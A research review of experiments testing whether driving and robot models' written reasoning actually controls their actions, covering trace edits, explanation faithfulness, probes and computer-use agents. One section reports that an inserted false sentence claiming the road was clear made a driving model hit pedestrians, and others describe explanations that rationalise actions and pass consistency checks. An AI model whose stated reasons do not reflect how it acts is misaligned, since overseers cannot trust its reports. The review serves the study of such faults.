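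ORION's words and speed agreed at least 74 per cent of the time in every kind of scene and at every distance. Alpamayo R1's agreement fell to 40 per cent close to a crossing pedestrian, and Alpamayo 1.5's fell to 13 per cent when a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead. But ORION's text was often false. When a pedestrian was in the lane more than 10 metres ahead, its text mentioned things that did not exist 60 to 72 per cent of the time. Close to red lights, almost half of its statements about the light's colour were wrong.

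Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low Alpamayo scores to timing. The car slows down early, and the text still calls for slowing down after the car has almost stopped. The measure may also be at fault, because it classed Alpamayo 1.5's choice as holding speed in all 1,204 cases where the car was moving at 2 to 4 metres per second and the text called for acceleration. A car has to accelerate through that range to get from a standstill to cruising speed.

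The measure ignores changes smaller than 10 per cent of the current speed. If the chosen speed applies a tenth of a second ahead, a car moving at 3 metres per second would have to accelerate briskly, at 3 metres per second squared or more, for the change to count. ORION's chosen speed came from a different controller than Alpamayo's, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

The researchers edited the models' traces to test whether the words affected the driving. In the Alpamayo models, they swapped the text and recomputed the internal states, so the expert received exactly what it would have if the model had written the new text itself. In ORION, they replaced the model's answers about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision before it produced its planning token.

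As a control, they reinserted each model's own text by the same method. The Alpamayo models' planned paths did not change, and ORION's changed by less than 2 millimetres. Any larger effect therefore came from the new text, not from inserting it.

ORION then drove along an empty road with a green light while the researchers supplied its text:

| Text that ORION received | Change in planned distance over 3 seconds (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
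|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 0.00 | 6.45 |
| A pedestrian blocks the lane, so stop | +0.19 | 8.17 |
| The light is red, so stop | +0.22 | 8.18 |
| Text it once wrote before braking | −0.43 | 5.43 |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 | 5.41 |
| "depicts" repeated 150 times in each answer | −3.72 | 3.53 |

Text that called for a stop made the car go faster. Text that ORION had once written before braking did slow the car down, even though it recommended keeping the same speed. Shuffling the words of that text made almost no difference. At many moments, the effect changed when the researchers altered the bland description of buildings and weather in the text, but not when they altered the important objects and the driving decision.

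The word "depicts" appeared in every scene description on this road. Repeating it to the length of the original text slowed the car about twice as much as that text did. Repeating it 150 times slowed the car far more, but repeating it three times made the car go faster.

ORION's text has a large effect on the path, but the effect does not follow the text's meaning. Nguyen and colleagues call the text epiphenomenal, which isn't quite right, because philosophers use that word for something that accompanies a process without affecting it.

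### A sentence that overrides the cameras

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of sentences. On the empty road, the distance the model planned to travel in two seconds fell by 0.35 metres with a sentence about a pedestrian blocking the lane and by 0.39 metres with one about a stationary car. It rose by 0.08 metres with a sentence calling for acceleration.

When the researchers kept inserting these sentences as the car drove, the effects accumulated. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 15 metres less than usual with the pedestrian sentence and 20 metres less with the stationary-car sentence. The acceleration sentence made no reliable difference, perhaps because nothing on the empty road was slowing the car down.

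On a suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. With the acceleration sentence in place of its own text, it finished the route every time.

The researchers then put obstacles in the road and kept inserting the sentence, which also stated that the road ahead was clear. When the model wrote its own text, the car always stopped. With the inserted sentence, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The sentence had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

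Four trials are too few to show that the pedestrian's position mattered, but the contrast with the stopped car is clear. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override vision only when the obstacle is not visually prominent. They would need to test more obstacles to know whether this depends on size, distance or something else. A model that follows its text can injure someone because of one false sentence.

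These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on its own camera recordings, and licensing restrictions kept the Uber team from testing them on similar data. CARLA's computer-generated images look different. If the model gets less information from unfamiliar images, the text can change the path more.

The imaginary speed bumps and animals suggest that the images did confuse Alpamayo. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of its effects as upper bounds, though they expect the directions to be correct. ORION learned to drive in CARLA, so its results do not have this problem.

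In a test with real images, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 explanations that called for conflicting behaviour in a single street scene. The model's planned path stayed the same, whichever of its inputs were masked. This shows that a connection between text and steering can go unused in a model that uses it elsewhere, though a single scene cannot show how common this is.

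### Blank cameras as a yardstick

The KAIST team (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) used far more real scenes. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, they tested both Alpamayo models on 349 recorded driving events, in the format NVIDIA designed the models for. They tested ORION on 799 scenes from another collection, and AutoVLA on both sets.

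They changed the stated decision by rewriting it (for example, from "nudge right" to "nudge left"), negating it with a fixed template, or substituting a decision from another scene. They also tried deleting the text and replacing it with meaningless tokens of the same length.

A model might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore paraphrased each text as a control and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

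$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_0) - D(a_P, a_0)$$

Here $a_0$ is the path the model plans with its own text, $a_T$ the path with edited text, $a_P$ the path with paraphrased text, and $D$ the average distance between matching points on two paths. The size of each effect was judged against how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to changes of meaning. Changing the decision in its text, in any of three ways, moved its path between 14.48 and 19.46 per cent as far as blanking its cameras did. Deleting the text had almost no effect. In most scenes the images probably lead to the same decision as the original text, so a correct explanation adds little, while a false one conflicts with the images.

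Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo R1's text had 15 per cent of the effect of blanking the text, and the other two ways of changing the decision had almost no effect. Missing or meaningless text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than a changed decision did. AutoVLA was trained to produce movements after either reasoning or a fixed phrase, so blank text may have disrupted it simply because it was unfamiliar.

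A model could follow its edited text perfectly and still score low, because the score is relative to the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking them removes everything in view, and it moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. Obeying a change from a small nudge right to a small nudge left might move the path by less than a metre. The largest effect of changed meaning, 19.46 per cent, therefore does not mean that text controls a fifth of the driving.

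The comparison between models is also uneven, because Manalu and colleagues edited Alpamayo's whole explanation but only part of the text in AutoVLA and ORION, where the unedited sentences may have supported the original decision. The distances do not show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for. For Alpamayo 1.5, the evidence about direction comes from the Uber experiments.

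In another experiment, the researchers changed the images instead of the text. They erased an object that a model had named as a reason for its driving from the camera images, then had the model write a new explanation and plan a new path. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, so the models were not just repeating stock phrases.

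But the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. When the truck was erased from the scene, its explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

### When a nudge looks like a contradiction

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their steering. In scenes where the text specified left or right, they checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 scenes in one collection and 66 of 74 in the other. Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the rate expected by chance.

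The side on which a path ends is a good test of a turn but a poor test of a nudge, because after a nudge the car may be back in the middle of its lane. *Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary shift to give an obstacle more room without crossing a lane line. In an out-of-lane nudge, the car briefly crosses the line and returns. A turn takes the car onto another road and changes its heading substantially, so the car ends up far to one side.

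Even a gentle bend can then decide the result. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second along a road that bends right with a radius $R$ of 500 metres. In six seconds it covers a distance $d$ of 60 metres, and the bend alone carries it sideways by about

$$\frac{d^2}{2R} = \frac{60^2}{2 \times 500} = 3.6 \text{ metres}$$

If the car moves half a metre left to pass a parked van and then returns to the middle of its lane, its path still ends 3.6 metres to the right of its original heading. The measure would count this as contradicting "nudge left", although the car did what its text described.

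The distances fit this explanation. In the first collection, the median endpoints of AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many of the paths were turns. The gap was 0.01 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.27 metres for Alpamayo R1. Gaps that small could mean that the models' paths did not depend on their text, or that most of the statements were about nudges. Manalu and colleagues do not separate nudges from turns, and the mismatches they illustrate for Alpamayo 1.5 are all nudges.

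Some contradictions are probably real. *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, a forum post by dedarrow, describes simulated drives in which Alpamayo R1 wrote that it would nudge left around a parked car but steered right and crashed. A fairer measure would record how far the car moves from the middle of its lane as it passes the obstacle. Researchers could also cancel out the effect of the road's bend by reversing the stated direction in the same scene and checking which way the path shifts at that point.

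According to NVIDIA, a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, can name its manoeuvres, such as yielding or changing lanes, as well as give the path. This could make it easier to score whether the model's words agree with its steering, but the name is also a report and could be wrong.

### Agreement from a shared cause

The table combines the evidence on agreement and dependence. The speed figures and the last column come from Nguyen and colleagues, and the rest comes from Manalu and colleagues. Where AutoVLA has two results, there is one for each collection of scenes.

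| Model | Speed agrees with text (%) | Path ends on stated side | Effect of rewritten decision (% of blanking) | Effect of deleted text (% of blanking) | Response to text calling for a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | not tested | 187 of 202; 66 of 74 | 8; 10 | 19; 26 | not tested |
| ORION | 74 to 100 | too few scenes | −1 | 7 | plans to go farther |
| Alpamayo R1 | 40 to 100 | 59 of 121 | 15 | 7 | slows slightly |
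| Alpamayo 1.5 | 13 to 100 | 71 of 155 | 19 | 0 | slows clearly |

In the models whose text and steering agree most, the steering depends least on what the text means. Problems with both agreement measures may exaggerate this pattern, but high agreement clearly does not require the steering to depend on the text's meaning.

AutoVLA's navigation instruction is an obvious shared cause of its words and its steering. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write that it is turning left and then turn left without using what it wrote. Suppose that the text gives the instructed direction with probability $p = 0.95$ and the steering follows the instruction with probability $q = 0.97$, and that their errors are unrelated. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

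$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) \approx 0.92$$

This is close to AutoVLA's result, although in the example the steering never depends on the text. If a researcher reversed a correct statement in the text, the steering would still follow the instruction 97 per cent of the time and the reversed text only 3 per cent. Similarly, a red light in the images can lead ORION both to write "slow down" and to slow down.

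AutoVLA's training also encourages this sort of agreement. Zhou and colleagues had a larger model write the explanations AutoVLA learned from, and gave that model the recorded driving action as a hint. AutoVLA can therefore copy these explanations well by producing text that suits the action, even if the action doesn't come from the text.

These results count against the initial prediction that a separate action output would weaken the effect of trace edits. AutoVLA has one stream, but relative to blank cameras, rewriting its decision moved its path less than the same edit did in either Alpamayo model. ORION, like the Alpamayo models, has a separate planner, but it did not follow the meaning of its text at all. The results fit better with the later prediction that the design and training of the link between trace and action matter more than the number of outputs. The two Alpamayo models support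 the part about training, because they share a basic design but differ in how strongly they follow their text.

### What reinforcement learning changed

In the Uber tests, sentences about a pedestrian and a stationary car shortened Alpamayo R1's planned distance by 4 and 7 centimetres, compared with 35 and 39 for Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and learns to favour those that earn higher rewards.

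*Alpamayo-R1* describes this training on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters. One reward depended on how well the model's explanation matched a reference explanation, as judged by another AI model. A separate reward depended on whether the explanation agreed with the planned path. Software translated the path into simple actions, such as steering left or braking gently, and gave the model a point if both the speed and the steering matched the text.

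Before reinforcement learning, the small model scored 0.62 for agreement. Rewarding only the explanations raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered agreement to 0.53, because the text described what a driver should do better than before but matched what this model would do less closely. Adding the reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85 without lowering the grade.

The higher score could come from changes in the words alone. Editing the trace is a better test of dependence, and it shows that Alpamayo 1.5 depends on its text more than Alpamayo R1 does, but not that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

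*Alpamayo-R1* describes the method, but NVIDIA says the released 10-billion-parameter version of R1 did not receive this training. Alpamayo 1.5 did, but NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) also lists a new backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, and support for navigation guidance. Nguyen and colleagues add that Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on more data. Manalu and colleagues are therefore mistaken that the two models differ only in the last stage of training.

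The training may also have made Alpamayo 1.5 worse at answering questions. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. Cosmos-Reason2 answered 70.6 per cent correctly, while Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA built on it, answered 36.9 per cent correctly. That is below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing, so some of its errors may be answers in the wrong format, which the researchers counted as incorrect.

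Chembu and colleagues blame rewards for agreement between a model's reasoning and its driving, but they compared the models only before and after all the driving training. To isolate the effect of the agreement reward, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the reward and one without, and run the same trace edits and questions on both.

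## A model that acts first and explains afterwards

The robot and driving models whose traces researchers edited all wrote their text before choosing a movement. A model can also choose first and explain afterwards, as people do when someone asks why they did something. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, compared the two orders at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Thinking first is DeepThinkVLA's order, in which the model writes a text $R$ from the images $V$ and the instruction $L$, then chooses an action $A$ from all three:

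$$P(A, R \mid V, L) = P(R \mid V, L)\,P(A \mid V, L, R)$$

Deciding first reverses this:

$$P(A, R \mid V, L) = P(A \mid V, L)\,P(R \mid V, L, A)$$

When the model acts before it explains, its action can depend only on the images and the instruction, while the explanation can also depend on the action. Editing the explanation cannot change the action, because the model has already chosen it.

Both equations hold for any probability distribution. If two models learned the same data perfectly, one producing the text first and the other the action first, they would therefore produce each pair of text and action equally often, and nobody could tell from the pairs which came first. In practice the order affects performance because models learn imperfectly.

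### A wrong trace before the decision

Li Auto's models use a 7-billion-parameter language model and produce text and actions in one stream. In the navigation task, the model gives a short command, such as "turn right", to guide a car through an underground car park to an exit, a lift hall, a zone or a floor. In the path task, it plans five points on a path towards a target, such as a parked car, on an open road.

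For the edit test, Lin and colleagues took a model that thinks first and replaced every navigation trace with the same text, which described an exit sign and concluded that the car should turn right. The model's F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong and missed answers, fell from 72.14 to 11.84. In a second test, they kept the model's description of the scene but reversed its chosen direction, and F1 fell to 16.80.

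The second test doesn't rule out simple copying of direction words, although Lin and colleagues argue that it does, because the words they reversed are the ones the model would copy. In their example, the edited trace mentions a left-turn sign for the lift and then concludes that the car should turn right. A model that repeated the last direction it had written would fail in the same way. Whether or not the model is copying, its command depends on the text. This makes it very different from DeepThinkVLA, another single network, whose success did not fall when researchers reversed its stated intentions.

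The text affected the path much less than the command. A fixed wrong trace raised the average path error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, and reversing directions in the trace raised it to 1.88 metres, though many path traces contained no direction to reverse. The command repeats a conclusion already in the text, but the text gives no coordinates for the path, so the model has to get them from the image.

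### What changed when the decision came first

Lin and colleagues measured how much the image and the text each contributed to the decision:

$$c_V = \log P(A \mid V, L) - \log P(A \mid \tilde V, L)$$

$$c_R = \log P(A \mid V, L, R) - \log P(A \mid V, L, \tilde R)$$

Here $A$ is the correct decision, $\tilde V$ is a black image and $\tilde R$ is meaningless filler of the same length as the original text. If the logarithms are natural, a $c_R$ of 1.81 means that the text made the correct decision about six times as likely, on a geometric average. The table gives the navigation results. The mixed model learned from equal numbers of examples in each order.

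| Training | Order when tested | F1 | Image, $c_V$ | Text, $c_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | no text | 73.49 | – | – |
| Think first | think first | 72.14 | 0.25 | 1.81 |
| Decide first | decide first | 74.50 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Mixed | think first | 71.71 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Mixed | decide first | 74.04 | 1.85 | 0 |

The zeros are guaranteed, because text that comes after a decision cannot contribute to it. The rise in the image's contribution is hard to interpret. If the original trace stays in place when the image is blacked out, it still contains what the model read from the image, such as the direction on an exit sign. A low $c_V$ would then show only that the text can replace the image, and the decision may still have depended heavily on vision.

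Both models wrote text before deciding, but the mixed model's text contributed far less than the text of the model that always thought first. Practice at deciding without text seems to have made the mixed model rely on text less even when it wrote some. This supports the prediction that training matters as well as wiring.

Lin and colleagues caution that their two main models differ in training as well as in the order in which they decide and explain. One learned to choose commands given a correct explanation, while the other learned from the image alone. The mixed model avoids this problem because the same weights were tested in both orders, although it had also been trained on both. It scored 2.33 points higher when it decided first, almost exactly the gap between the separately trained models.

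A stricter test would take a model trained only to reason before deciding and make it decide first. Lin and colleagues describe this test but report no driving results for it. They did reverse the order without retraining in two general models that answer questions about videos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-R1. Both scored 1.1 to 4.1 points higher on all three sets of questions when they answered first. Those models were not choosing movements, so the result is only indirect evidence about driving.

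Lin and colleagues gave the same navigation training to three versions of the model that had received different amounts of earlier training. Writing out its reasoning before acting raised F1 by 5.2 points for the version with the least earlier training, and lowered it by 1.3 and 1.4 points for the other two. They conclude that explicit reasoning helps weak models and hinders strong ones.

The quality of the text mattered too. Shorter traces with almost no irrelevant detail raised the strongest model's navigation score to 73.85, slightly above its score without text. They also cut its path error to 1.74 metres, compared with 1.80 metres when it decided first. The models that decided first had learned from the original, wordier text, so it isn't clear which order would perform better if both used the shorter traces.

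The robot evidence is weaker. OpenVLA completed 67.1 per cent of a set of simulated tasks when it generated its reasoning before its action, and 69.2 per cent when it generated the action first. The difference is about 19 trials in 900, which chance could easily produce.

### Text that shapes training but not the action

Speed is a strong reason to decide before explaining. Li Auto's navigation commands take 3 tokens and its explanations average 130, so a car that stops generating after the command gets it about 44 times sooner, but produces no explanation.

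Several other designs from 2026 keep the benefit of training on text without waiting for text before acting. One is ERVLA, which trains on a random mix of examples with and without reasoning traces. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* reports that ERVLA succeeded on 86.9 per cent of LIBERO-Plus tasks, compared with 70.8 per cent for a version that never learned from traces.

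*TacitVLA* (2026) sets up a cleaner comparison than Li Auto's, because its two models learn from the same sequences and differ only in whether the action expert can use the trace's tokens. In tasks that require memory, however, each subtask the model writes goes into a list that it reads at later steps. Editing the text would then not affect the current movement but could change a later one, and an overseer who checked only the current movement would miss the effect.

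Other designs remove the words. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) describes a model that starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces it with internal states during training. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, train a model to produce lists of numbers that they call continuous thoughts, which a person cannot read. A second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the first's, has to predict the right movements from the same thoughts. The model's average success on a set of altered robot tasks was 64.0 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for π0.5.

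### Making the action depend on the text

Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues took the opposite approach in *PARC* (2026). They first trained π0.5 with two common kinds of trace, detailed plans and subtasks. The action expert gave most of its attention to the images and little to the text. Attention measures how heavily one part of a network weights another when combining information, and they note that attention to an input does not prove that the actions depend on it.

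They then designed a recipe called ARC, in which each trace describes the current situation, why it matters, what effect the next action should have and what the robot should avoid. Other AI models wrote 1.2 million such traces for existing robot recordings. The expert attended to these traces much more, but its movements still changed little when a trace contradicted the recorded action, so high attention evidently did not mean that the text controlled the arm.

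To change this, Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced about 5 per cent of the traces with false ones and added a penalty:

$$\max(0,\; m - d)^2$$

Here $d$ is the average difference between the model's movement and the recorded one, and $m$ is 0.3 on the scale the model uses for movements. With a false trace, the model avoids the penalty only by moving differently from the recording, so it learns what not to do without seeing an example of what to do instead. Every false trace also began with an instruction not to grasp the target, so the model could have learned to react to that phrase alone. Edits that name another object or direction would better test whether the model follows the meaning of the trace. A second model with a larger language component, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, already produced different movements when traces conflicted and did not need the penalty.

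On 120 simulated tasks, ARC raised π0.5's success rate from 28.0 to 45.3 per cent with standard instructions and from 15.2 to 45.1 per cent with vague ones. The trace seems to supply the detail that a vague instruction leaves out. A separate 35-billion-parameter model writes the traces while the robot runs, because the robot models are less reliable at writing traces than at using them. The text is therefore closer to an instruction than to a report by the model that moves the arm. Puthumanaillam and colleagues warn that when a robot relies more on language, mistakes in the text can carry over into its movements.

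### Whether a later explanation can be faithful

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves an action from reasoning that reflects how the model chose it. Under their strictest definition, a reasoning trace is faithful only if everything that influences the action passes through it. An explanation written after the action can never meet this standard, but it can still name the true cause. For example, a driver who says "I braked because of the child" can be right even though she says it after braking.

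A single network has the information it would need to do this. When it writes its explanation, it can use the chosen action and the internal states it computed from the images while choosing that action. A backbone with a one-way link to its action expert, like MolmoBot's, has only part of this information.

Having access to the cause does not mean that the model will name it. In the decide-first order, training minimises

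$$-\log P(R^{*} \mid V, L, A^{*})$$

where $A^{*}$ is the correct action and $R^{*}$ is the explanation in the training data. At Li Auto, another AI model wrote the original explanations from the image, the instruction and a list of relevant things in the scene. It had no information about why the driving model would choose anything. Suppose the driving model turns right mainly because most exits in its training data were on the right. It still earns full credit for citing the exit sign. Like a split-brain patient explaining his left hand's choice, it has an action and a visible scene from which to build a plausible reason. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the later explanations were true.

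Rewarding consistency does not guarantee that a model's explanation describes how it chose its action. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with a critic that checks whether the text fits the scene, whether each step follows from the last and whether the path fits the text. They show that a faithful trace would pass every check, but so can a trace that merely rationalises an action the model computed some other way. *LM-X* (2026) similarly warns that when a robot model predicts its progress and the next event alongside each movement, the stated event may not be what determined the movement.

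Some evidence favours explanations written after the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on eight models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers removed one object from each picture, measured how much the probabilities of the answers changed, and checked whether the explanations mentioned the object. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it changes the probabilities more. On one set of questions, the average correlation was 0.303 for explanations written after the answer and 0.200 for those written before it. On the other set, the averages were 0.264 and 0.129. Later explanations did better in all 16 comparisons.

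Part of this advantage may come from noise. When a model thinks first, it writes new text for each picture, and small differences in that text can change its answer. In one model, running a picture through the editing software without removing anything shifted the answers by 0.079 on average when the model thought first and by 0.035 when it answered first. Such random shifts would lower the correlation even if the explanations were equally good.

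The correlations are also low, and the explanations might fail Nisbett and Wilson's test, which is whether they are more accurate than an outsider's. Objects that are relevant to the question are more likely to affect the answer, and any sensible explanation is more likely to mention them.

### Two models with different reasons

A better experiment would use two copies of a decide-first driving model that make the same choices for different reasons. Researchers could train one to follow exit signs and the other to follow arrows on the floor, then confirm which cue each copy used by testing both on scenes where the sign and the arrow conflict. They would next train both copies to explain their choices, using the same examples, with each cue mentioned equally often. Finally, they would check again that neither copy had switched cues.

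The test would use new scenes in which the sign and the arrow agree. Both copies turn the same way, and the researchers ask each which cue it followed. An outsider who sees only the scene and the turn has no way to tell the copies apart. If the outsider names the sign with probability $s$, it is right about the first copy with probability $s$ and about the second with probability $1 - s$, so its average accuracy is

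$$\frac{s + (1 - s)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If the copies name the cues they follow much more than half the time, their explanations must draw on an internal difference between them. The researchers should also ask each copy to describe both cues. A copy that follows signs might mention them only because it has become bad at seeing arrows. Its explanation would still be useful to an overseer, but would not show that the copy has access to its reason for turning.

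If the copies do no better than half, the information may be unavailable when they generate the text, or training may never have rewarded them for using it. To find out, researchers could reward explanations that name the cue whose removal changes the decision, then test the copies on decisions that depend on other cues, such as barriers or painted lines. Success on the new cues would mean the information was already available before this extra training.

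## Models that produce words and actions in one stream

Li Auto's models, AutoVLA and many computer-use agents (programs that operate a computer) write words and actions in one stream. A computer-use agent writes a sentence about what it will do, then writes the coordinates of a click as more text. It has no separate action head, so if its words and clicks still don't match, separate outputs can't be the only cause of such mismatches. A similar mismatch can appear in models that look at a picture and only answer questions about it.

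### The third leg of an ostrich

Vision-language models often answer from what is usual and overlook what is in the picture. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, using 197 pairs of images. Each pair had a normal image and one edited to change the correct number, such as an ostrich with a third leg. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the right number for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same number for both images. A high report criterion cannot explain these errors, because the model had to give a number and gave the wrong one.

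Zhou and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to read the count from the model's internal state at the end of the question. In 49.8 per cent of the edited images for which the model gave the familiar number, a probe at a middle layer put most of its probability on the true number, before the probabilities at later layers shifted towards the familiar one. The figure was 62.5 per cent for a version with 7 billion parameters.

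The model's architecture does not seem to have prevented it from answering correctly, since further training on such pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy from 11.6 to 65.2 per cent on the images the researchers analysed.

Ordinary tests can hide this weakness. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about photographs, about half of the answers did not change as the researchers blurred the photographs until no outlines were left. More than 90 per cent of those answers were right.

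### Stones and distances

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, built a small model to find out where counting fails. They trained it to count characters in text up to 99, but black stones on a Go board only up to 49. When a board had 50 or more stones, the model's accuracy fell to zero. A probe trained on the boards with fewer stones still identified which points held a black stone, and adding up its outputs gave the correct total even for 120 stones.

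The researchers did the adding, so this does not show that the model had the total. A second task gives better evidence. The model saw a board and a list of characters and had to say whether the number of stones matched the number of characters. With 50 to 99 stones it was right more than 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A rough sense of quantity may be enough for that, but the model was evidently using information about quantities that it could not name. It answered in words on both tasks, so the difference came from what it was asked. Pang and colleagues report the same kind of failure in the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

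*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested how well models judge distances in computer-generated scenes of simple shapes such as cubes and spheres. One question was whether an object would fit through the gap between two others. In one scene, a cube looks too wide for the gap only because it is nearer the camera. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not fit, but all three answered correctly when Dan gave them a map of the scene from above.

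To find out where the information was lost, Dan examined the internal states of two smaller models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes of those states accounted for 93 and 89 per cent of the variation in the objects' depth, respectively. But when the models mapped the objects from above by writing out their positions, the ratio of depth to width was 0.25 and 0.31 of its true value.

The comparison favours the probes, which learned from the true positions, while the models had no practice at drawing these maps. A simple formula fitted to measurements of the picture, without using the models, accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in depth. Dan therefore concludes only that the information in the picture reached the language model, not that the model had worked out the layout of the scene.

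### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that information can be extracted from a model, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by swapping internal states between runs, as Grant and colleagues did with robot models.

Zhou and colleagues ran the 3-billion-parameter model on each normal image and replaced its state at the end of the question with the state from the edited image. Replacing the state in the middle layers, where probes could often read the true count, hardly affected the answer. The effect more than tripled late in the network, at layer 27. Nearly all of the increase came from that layer's attention to the rest of the prompt.

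Even swapping the state at the last layer raised the log-odds of the true number over the familiar one by only 0.301 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. The model computes its answer directly from that state, so this is the whole effect of edits such as giving the ostrich a third leg.

The model may still use the count in the middle layers, despite the weak effect there. The rest of the prompt still held the normal picture, so later layers could have drawn on it and undone the swap. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, avoided this problem by swapping the states at every position that holds the image. They asked simple questions, such as the colour of an outlined shape, and used pairs of images about which the model had answered correctly.

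In early and middle layers, Xu and colleagues' swap moved the answer towards that of the other image more often than a control swap did. At the last layer they tested, it no longer did so consistently, although probes could still read some of the answers there. By then the model may already have copied the information it needed to the place where it writes its answer, so the original would still be readable but would no longer affect the answer.

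Dan also swapped the encoded depths of two objects in the models' internal states, at four times the natural size of the change. This reversed 6.7 to 8.8 per cent of the answers about which object was closer, compared with 2.1 to 2.9 per cent for random changes. The models therefore made some use of the depth information the probes had read, but not much.

A model may also have every fact it needs and fail to combine them. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models eight cards with costs, weights and other details, and asked for three cards that together met every condition. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly on its own but chose a valid set only 19.75 per cent of the time. In smaller models, probes identified the cards in the solution better than chance. But having some information about each card may not be enough to work out which three fit the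 budget together.

Dai and colleagues then changed one card to make it a tempting wrong choice, and kept the cases where this misled the model. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with four cards, they replaced the model's internal states with those from the unchanged puzzle. Doing this at the first layer corrected 96 per cent of the errors, while states from an unrelated puzzle corrected none. Replacing the states at layer 24 still corrected 88 per cent, but at layer 27 it corrected 3 per cent.

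The early success is unsurprising, because replacing every state at the first layer is almost the same as giving the model the unchanged picture. The experiment shows how late the decision can still change, but not that the model had found the right answer and then failed to use it.

Reasoning in text can help a model combine what it has seen. Without it, the four models that Xu and colleagues tested answered 87 to 91 per cent of simple questions correctly, but only 58.6 per cent of left-or-right questions that combined several judgements. Reasoning in text raised the share of image pairs for which the models got both answers right from 21.0 to 61.8 per cent.

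### A thought and then a click

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) monitored a computer-use agent on 361 desktop tasks. A single model, qwen3.7-plus, reads the screenshot, writes its reasoning and gives the coordinates of each click, with no separate model to locate the target. When such an agent's click doesn't match what it wrote, it may have misplaced the click, the screen may have changed, or its written reasoning may not have determined the click.

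A pointing error occurs when the agent chooses the right target but misses it. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) defines this error strictly. The reasoning must name the correct visible target, the type of action must be suitable, and only the coordinates or another low-level detail can be wrong.

These errors fit the prediction that reports describe goals better than movements, but they may also occur because pointing is harder than naming. If a screen has 50 buttons and each is equally likely to be the target, naming the right one takes 5.6 bits of information. On a screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a button of 40 by 20 pixels covers one part in 1,152, so specifying a location that precisely takes about 10.2 bits.

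An agent can also miss a target it located correctly, because the screen changes before it clicks. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) had agents click on a moving balloon. In one example, the agent chose the right place in the image it had seen, but the balloon moved while the agent was reasoning and the click missed by 84 pixels. When Chen and Wang updated the position of the pending click from a newer image, success at the higher speeds rose from 0 to 100 per cent, even though the model took just as long to respond.

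Another agent, which plans and locates targets in separate steps, succeeded 96 per cent of the time when the task accepted late responses, but only 29 per cent when the task moved on without waiting. *NaturalGAIA* (2025) attributes some failures of phone agents to the same problem, such as when a pop-up appears while the model is still reasoning. Unlike people reaching for a moving target, these agents can correct a pending click only if engineers build in this ability.

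A timing error and a pointing error look the same in a record of the agent's text and clicks. To tell them apart, someone has to check the click against the screenshot the agent used. If the click was right for that image, the error was in timing.

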